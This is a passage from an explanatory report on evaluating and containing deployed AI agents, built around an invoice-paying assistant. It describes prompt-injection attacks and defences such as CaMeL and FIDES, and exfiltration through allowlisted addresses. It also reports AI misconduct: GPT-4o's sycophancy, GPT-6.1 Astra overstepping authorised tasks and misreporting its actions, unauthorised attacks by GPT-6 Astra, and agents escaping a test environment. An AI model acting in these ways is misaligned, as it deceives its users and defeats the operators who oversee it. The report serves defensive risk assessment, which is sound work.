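| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read the invoice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside text | Change the details of a step, but not add one |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | Falsify the answer for that invoice |
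| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | Falsify a value that the planning model passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Whatever the rest of the design allows, since this pattern protects against instructions in the request |

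Most of these patterns still let an attacker falsify values such as account numbers, which is enough to commit fraud. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it improves on the dual-model design he proposed in 2023. In the paper's example of the problem, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces the address, and the document goes to the attacker even though the planning model never reads the notes.

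In CaMeL, the planning model translates the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a rule before each action. For instance, it might send an e-mail only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise ask the user.

At the wholesaler, a clerk might ask the assistant to pay an invoice. The program would read the invoice, have a model without tools extract the supplier and the amount, look up the supplier's account in the approved list, and draft the payment. The payment rule would accept account numbers only from that list, so a forged number on the invoice would have no effect. The amount is harder to protect because it has to come from the invoice. The rule could check it against the order in the ledger and send any mismatch to a clerk.

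*FIDES*, a similar system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also considers how much information an answer can carry. A model without tools reads the untrusted text and may return only "yes" or "no", or one item from a short list. If the model is asked whether an e-mail requests a change of bank details, a hidden instruction in the e-mail can change the answer from "yes" to "no" but can't pass on a new command.

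### What separation costs

The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read. Several papers have measured how many tasks agents complete under such restrictions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with planted attacks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. *ClawGuard* (2026) tested a system that blocks certain actions unless a person approves them.

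| Source | Comparison | Less restricted | More restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* | Ordinary agent with GPT-4o on banking tasks, without and with rule checks | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on banking tasks, without and with rule checks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | AgentDojo's built-in defence alone, then with added rules | 83.7% | 62.5% with rules on where data came from; 33.2% with FIDES's rules |
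| *ClawGuard* | Work on websites, operating systems and software, as a share of what the unrestricted agent achieved | 100% | 87.4% with no approvals; 95.1% with up to three per task |

How much these limits reduce task completion depends heavily on the type of work. In the GPT-4o experiment, rule checks cut completion of tasks in the messaging program Slack from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent but did not reduce completion of travel tasks. The CaMeL figures have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points because they come from only 16 tasks, each run three times.

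A better design can recover some of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent that completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with checks switched on, partly because its planning model can mark certain outside values as trusted before it reads any outside text. Each exception weakens the protection. With another model, removing the exceptions reduced completion from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

The same experiment shows why a benchmark can't settle whether the rule checks are worth having. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL resisted 239 of 240 attacks without the checks and 231 of 231 with them, and it completed many more tasks without them. The reason to keep the checks is that, by design, they also restrict attacks nobody has included in a benchmark. A buyer who looked only at the results would miss this and switch them off.

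Separation also takes time and money. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports an average of 188 seconds per task for its protected agent and 28 seconds for an unprotected one. That delay would hardly matter for invoices that the assistant processes overnight, but it would annoy a clerk waiting for an answer. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for agents that use a web browser, cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

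The main counterargument is that most of these figures for lost usefulness come from agents that have to handle many kinds of task, and a narrower agent may lose less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an e-mail assistant's choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text, so fixing the plan in advance would sacrifice little usefulness. They support this with worked examples, not measurements. The wholesaler's routine of reading the invoice, finding the order and drafting the payment is similarly predictable. An invoice with the note "please deduct last month's credit note" doesn't fit the routine and can go to a clerk. Before buying a system, the wholesaler can count how many of its invoices contain such requests.

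### The most the assistant could lose

Suppose the wholesaler lets the assistant send 200 of its roughly 500 daily payments without a clerk, after a test has put the failure rate at no more than 1 per cent. If the payment service rejects anything above €2,000, the expected loss from errors is at most

200 × 0.01 × €2,000 = €4,000 a day.

With a cap of €200, the average loss is at most €400. Both figures assume that every failure loses the full capped amount and that nobody recovers any of it. Losses on some days could be well above the average. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent and failures are independent, five or more payments will fail on about one day in 20, which could cost €10,000 or more with the higher cap.

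More testing can have the same effect as a lower cap. If a test of 2,995 invoices instead of 300 finds no failures, it supports an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, and the expected loss with the €2,000 cap is then also at most €400. Lowering the cap is quicker, but it leaves more invoices for the clerks.

For attacks, the wholesaler should assume success and add up all the payments the permissions allow. It should not use the failure rate, because a fraudster who finds wording that works will use it again. The total is €400,000 a day for 200 payments of €2,000, or €40,000 with the lower cap of €200. These totals hold only if the payment service limits the number of payments. Without such a limit, a hijacked assistant could send 10,000 payments of €200 overnight and lose €2 million.

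A cap on the daily total closes this gap. If the cap is €20,000 and a bookkeeper checks the bank statement every five working days, the company can lose at most €100,000 before the check. The finance director doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to decide whether the company could survive that loss. The list of approved accounts makes theft harder, because the fraudster would also have to control an account on the list.

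Leaked data has no such cap. One message can contain the whole price list, the wholesaler can't take it back, and the damage depends on who receives it. The wholesaler can only limit what the assistant can read and where it can send it. If the ledger covers 3,000 suppliers and the assistant can read all of it, one hidden instruction puts all their prices at risk. If the assistant can read only the records of the supplier whose invoice it is processing, the instruction can expose only prices that supplier already knows. David C's advice that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it reads leads to the same design. The assistant must also start each invoice with an empty memory, or one supplier's prices could appear in its work for the next.

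### Widening access in stages

The six agencies suggest widening an agent's access in phases and setting rules that automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A plan for the accounts assistant might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Most that an attack could take in a day | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
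| 1 | Write drafts from a copy of the ledger, which nobody pays | No money | 300 drafts without a wrong payee or amount; testers fail to break any limit |
| 2 | Write drafts for a clerk to release | Whatever the clerk releases | 2,995 further drafts without such an error |
| 3 | Send payments of up to €200 to approved accounts | €20,000, the daily cap | 2,995 payments without such an error |
| 4 | Send payments of up to €2,000 to approved accounts | €20,000, the daily cap | |

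The cap on each payment rises between stages 3 and 4, but the daily cap doesn't. A long clean record shows that ordinary errors are rare, which justifies larger payments. It is weak evidence about fraud, since perhaps nobody has attacked the assistant yet. The daily cap should therefore depend on what the wholesaler can afford to lose. The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would keep the assistant at stage 2, unless the wholesaler can defend treating €200 payments as low-risk.

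Permissions can also grow without a plan. In the agencies' example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, the company reviews the permissions only at launch, and other agents come to rely on the agent. An attacker gets in by taking over a minor tool connected to it, and the logs look legitimate because they show the agent's own identity. The evidence collected at launch doesn't help, because nobody has checked since then whether the access is still justified. Permissions that expire unless somebody renews them would force the company to check. The wholesaler could also compare the assistant's actual permissions with the approved ones every month and require new approval for any addition.

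### Approvals that nobody reads

Meta's rule, CaMeL and the second stage of the plan all rely on people to approve actions. In August 2026, Willison relayed the results of a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic checker would have blocked 89 per cent of those actions.

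Anthropic sells the product that contains this checker, and approving a programming command differs from releasing a payment. But the result supports Srivastava's rule of giving human review no credit until somebody has measured it.

Asking for permission less often may help. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* asked 3.8 times per task on average, and remembering earlier answers cut this to 1.5. One task early in the test still needed 57 requests. Remembered permissions can also stay in force after the reason for granting them is gone. The wholesaler could instead let fixed rules handle routine cases and ask the clerk only about changed bank details, amounts that don't match an order, and payments above the cap.

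Better models may eventually make most of these limits unnecessary, but for now the wholesaler has better grounds for using a resistant model as an additional safeguard than for removing the cap. Meta says its own rule should apply only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. According to the same post by Willison, an outside firm hired by Anthropic made 720 attempts across 72 attack scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the automatic checker. But if repeated attempts at the same scenario add little information, the 72 scenarios rule out only success rates above about 4 per cent, and only for scenarios like those tested. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review published in September, concludes that existing defences reduce the risk only partly.

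### Permitted harm and faulty limits

An assistant can do damage without exceeding its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. At the wholesaler, the assistant could pay a genuine supplier twice while staying within both the list and the caps.

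Narrower permissions prevent some of this. Instead of a general tool for sending money, the wholesaler can give the assistant a tool that pays one open invoice once. Such limits can't catch every wrong amount, so accuracy tests are still needed, but the tests no longer have to cover every harm that a general payment tool would allow.

Limits can also contain mistakes. Willison has collected cases in which a product restricted its agent to a list of approved web addresses, but data still got out through an address on the list. One list contained an address whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received the data. Another included, by default, a public service where anyone can collect incoming messages. Both vendors could truthfully have told a buyer that their product restricted outgoing traffic.

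The software that enforces a limit may have faults too. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. The paper presents a new interpreter with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of fault. The proofs don't cover wrong labels, however. If an administrator marks all e-mail from known suppliers as trusted, a fraudster who takes over a supplier's mailbox can get past an interpreter that works perfectly.

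The wholesaler therefore needs to test its limits as well as document them. Before launch, and again after any change to the login, the list of approved accounts or the payment service, a tester can try to pay an unlisted account, exceed each cap, open another supplier's records and send a file outside the company. The daily cap and the list should work independently, so that a mistake in one doesn't disable the other. If somebody adds a fraudster's account to the list by mistake, the cap still limits the loss to €20,000 a day.

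## What deployed systems and their operators have shown

Test results and access limits are evidence about how a system will behave in use, so it makes sense to compare them with what happened after deployment. Hospitals are a good place to do this because they keep records on every patient, which researchers can check a system's warnings against.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a statistical formula, far simpler than a language model, but the hospitals, like the wholesaler, needed to know whether the developer's test results would hold for their own cases.

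Epic reported that its sepsis model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure that works like the detectability score in Ahuja's experiment. It is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a check of the model on close to 40,000 stays at their own hospital, where it scored 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model flagged nearly one patient in five. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight of them to find one case. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

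Both figures can be right, because Epic and the Michigan researchers counted different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can score well by recognising patients whom doctors have already begun to treat. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one.

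The software firm could overstate the accounts assistant's accuracy in the same way. If it counts a draft as correct whenever a clerk releases it, the measured accuracy will be 100 per cent when clerks release every draft without reading it.

Other hospitals also got lower scores than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares the scores on the same measure for the five tools with more than one study.

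| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Independent studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

In independent studies, the deterioration tool did about as well as Epic had reported and the readmission tool nearly as well, but the other three did much worse. A hospital that had only Epic's figures could not have known which tools would perform as reported. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Epic, since a few of the studies covered only particular groups, such as cancer patients.

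The combined scores also hide large differences between hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. These differences support Littlewood and Strigini's warning about applying a test result from one environment to another.

A result can also go out of date at the hospital that measured it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. One possible reason is that the model had not been updated for the change in patients.

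### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adapt to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The four systems measured scores of 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had adapted the new version before using it, so the study does not show how well it works without that step.

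Even when a model scores well, each hospital has to choose the risk score that triggers an alert. To catch 60 per cent of the cases, the University of Michigan needed to set the alert at a risk score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. The wholesaler faces the same problem if the software firm recommends that clerks check every draft with a stated confidence below 80 per cent, because that threshold may suit another customer's invoices but not the wholesaler's.

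The results also depend on whether researchers count patients or alerts. At alert thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that count, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

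The calculation left out the 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within the first hour, before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs. A setting that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases therefore catches only 42 per cent of all cases. The wholesaler should likewise ask how many invoices the software firm left out of its test, for example because the scans were too blurred to read.

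Wong and colleagues collected their data after the new version went live. Its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The hospitals' sepsis rates stayed about the same, so this effect was probably small. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

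According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. If approvals expired, as Srivastava proposes, an organisation would at least have to look at the newer evidence before continuing to use a system.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. Users complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed harmful ideas, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update.

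According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the evaluations it ran before releasing the update "generally looked good". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its internal testers did not explicitly flag it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, they had no explicit instructions to look for it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some did warn that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over these impressions.

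The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery and can rate a more sycophantic model higher. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, writing that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably made the problem worse. The wholesaler could make a similar mistake by asking its clerks which version of the assistant they prefer. They may well choose the one that raises fewer queries, even if it does so by accepting forged e-mails about a change of bank.

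The testers' impressions were also weak evidence, and a company that stopped every release because something felt odd would release very little. A reasonable rule would require somebody to investigate such an objection and record the findings before the launch. If a clerk says the assistant has become "too sure of itself", for instance, the wholesaler can compare the assistant's stated confidence with its errors on a few hundred old invoices.

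In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and its standing instructions to the model, let more users test models before deployment, and widen its evaluations. More importantly for release decisions, the journalist Carl Franzen reported that OpenAI would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block an update. Before this, a model could apparently behave badly in ways that everyone had discussed and still not fail any requirement.

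### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

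The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persist through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. At the wholesaler, the obstacle might be a payment service that rejects a draft because the supplier's account isn't on the approved list. A model that gives up easily would report the rejection to the clerk, while a more persistent one might search old e-mails for another account in the supplier's name and try that. A test that only counted completed payments would rank the persistent model higher.

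OpenAI released the shelved model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had a similar weakness. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, UK AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, sometimes after being told explicitly what was out of scope. UK AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

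Press reports give no measured threshold separating the model OpenAI released from the one it held back, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set one before it saw the results. They also can't check whether the decision was right, because nobody outside the company has used GPT-6.1 Astra on real work. The case shows that a company can stop a launch a few weeks away because of evidence gathered before deployment, even when it has strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

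### What developers of frontier models commit to

Developers of the most capable models publish documents that describe when they would hold a model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

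| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also left themselves discretion at important moments, for example by saying only that they "may consider" a pause in development. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

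This vagueness can make a framework hard to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For example, it would be hard to fine a company for deciding against a pause if it had only promised to "consider" one.

The scores have limitations. Scoring involves judgement, and one of the reviewers, Siméon Campos, is also the lead author of the earlier framework from which the criteria come. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether the commitments exist, not how good they are. They read only what the companies had published, and a company may do more than it writes down, or less. They also acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry.

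These frameworks deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model reads invoices correctly. But the wholesaler can judge its own supplier's promises in the same way, by asking how an outsider could tell that the supplier had broken each one. An outsider could check a promise to run the wholesaler's 300 forged e-mails before every change of model and send it the results within a day, but not a promise to "test thoroughly before major updates".

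### Containment during tests

Tests themselves can also cause damage. Digital Trends describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers. In September, another OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused work in which its most capable models use tools.

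Operators therefore need evidence that the test environment itself is contained before they run the first test. The wholesaler plans to try the assistant on a copy of the ledger with a dummy bank connection. If somebody leaves the real bank's credentials in a settings file, the assistant could send real money to accounts the testers invented. A tester should first try to reach the real bank, the live ledger and an outside mailbox from inside the test environment, and confirm that every attempt fails.

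The wholesaler also needs to know how quickly it can stop a test. An assistant accidentally connected to the live system would process about 150 invoices in two and a half hours, at a rate of 500 per eight-hour day. A rehearsal would show whether the person who receives the alarm is authorized and able to switch the assistant off.

### What has to be left to monitoring

Even a well-contained, realistic test leaves some questions open until the system is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views on these questions for NIST. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 with staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on a review of 87 papers.

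They give several reasons why tests before release fall short. Models can give inconsistent outputs and can recognise a test, as the experiments also found, and controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A system can also have unexpected effects when an organisation builds it into its work, or when that work changes. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The table applies each category to the accounts assistant and adds a difficulty that the experts or papers raised.

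| Category | Question for the wholesaler | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the drafts still correct after suppliers change their invoices? | The right answers for new cases may come late, cost money or never come |
| Operations | Does the assistant keep working at month-end? | Records are scattered over several systems |
| Human factors | Do the clerks still read the drafts? | People ignore feedback forms, or only dissatisfied people fill them in |
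| Security | Is somebody attacking the assistant? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the assistant still meet the rules wherever the wholesaler trades? | Rules change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | What happens to suppliers if most of their customers use the same assistant? | Reports of single incidents don't capture wide effects |

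The lack of right answers is a serious problem for the wholesaler. Suppliers will complain if they are paid too little but may keep quiet if they are paid too much, so a count of complaints would miss many of the expensive errors. A clerk can estimate the error rate more fairly by checking a random sample of payments against the original documents. If the error rate rises to 1 per cent, checking 50 payments a day gives a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one error within five working days. Even at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 22 per cent, so a single error doesn't prove that the assistant has become worse, but it is a reason to check more payments.

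Workshop participants also asked whether organisations had established a performance baseline, and said that organisations need thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review. A test before deployment can supply the baseline. If the assistant made three errors in 2,000 test invoices, the wholesaler can compare the monthly figures with that rate. Without such a test, the wholesaler could monitor the assistant for a year and not know whether 20 errors a month were normal.

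Monitoring creates problems of its own. Full records of what the assistant read and wrote would contain the suppliers' confidential prices, so somebody has to protect the records too. Qualified staff are hard to find, and the software firm and the laboratory may each have information that the wholesaler needs but little incentive to share it. Rao and colleagues report these problems as participants and papers described them, without measuring how common each one is or proposing a minimum that every operator should monitor.

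One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The same bias affects the cases of Epic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which became public because the systems were widely used or the companies were famous. These cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. A wholesaler would be unlikely to make the news if it stopped using an assistant after three wrong payments, or if its assistant had worked well for two years.

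### How teams evaluate the agents they run

Surveys can include systems that get less publicity. *Measuring Agents in Production* draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilots and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its analysis focuses on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilots. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages describe far fewer than 86 systems.

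Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production. Much of their evidence therefore comes from real users after release, when mistakes already have consequences. A/B tests can also mislead, as the GPT-4o update shows. The other five built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The wholesaler could build one from its past invoices with a modest amount of work, and could then have better evidence than most of these teams.

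Some teams had no set of test tasks because they work in regulated fields with no public data, where experts needed months to collect and label examples. Others adapt their agent so much for each client that one set would not fit them all. Feedback can also be slow. One team with an agent for insurance work learned of the agent's errors only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

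When the survey asked how respondents evaluate their agents, 74 per cent said they use human checks, 52 per cent a model as a judge, and 42 per cent fixed rules. Only 31 people answered, so 74 per cent is 23 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 per cent. They probably weren't a random sample, because many came through the researchers' own networks and events. In a separate question, only 39 per cent said they compare their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work.

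Most teams limit what their agents can do on their own. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed prescribe the order of the work. Some agents can only read data, or have the same access rights as the employee who uses them. Teams often start with their own staff as users because errors do less harm there. The plan to start the accounts assistant with drafts that nobody pays would be consistent with these practices.

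The study cannot show that these habits make agents succeed. It covers only agents that reached a pilot or production, so it leaves out projects that followed the same habits and failed. It also relies on what people said about their own systems. The researchers are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could reveal how often the agents fail.

### Practice compared with the experiments

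Practitioners' accounts and experimental results both show that reliability is a problem. In the survey, 38 per cent of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, far more than chose compliance or governance. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Some interviewed teams keep an old model running beside a new one because the new one breaks prompts and workflows that depended on the old one. Vishwarupe and colleagues saw the same kind of dependence in their experiment on safeguards.

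Interviewed teams said they prioritize output quality and rely on restrictions such as read-only access to take care of security implicitly. Yet 69 per cent of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing the ledger but not from telling one supplier what another charges. In tests by Baek and colleagues, agents leaked data even without an attacker. A team that checks only the quality of the work could miss such leaks for a long time.

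The reliance on human checks is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which few testers refused a dangerous command. A doctor who reads an agent's recommendation may pay more attention than a paid tester who approves one command after another. But *Measuring Agents in Production* reports only that people check the output and not how many errors they catch, so it gives no reason to assume that they do better than the testers.

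Several interviewed teams save their experts' time by having a second model rate its confidence in each answer and sending the low-confidence answers to an expert. Ahuja and Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence often predicted errors poorly, but they studied models that rated their own answers, and a second model may do better or worse. Two of the teams also send experts a random sample of the high-confidence answers. The wholesaler can do the same with little extra work. If the clerk finds errors as often among the high-confidence drafts as among the rest, the confidence score isn't helping, and she has to go back to checking every draft.
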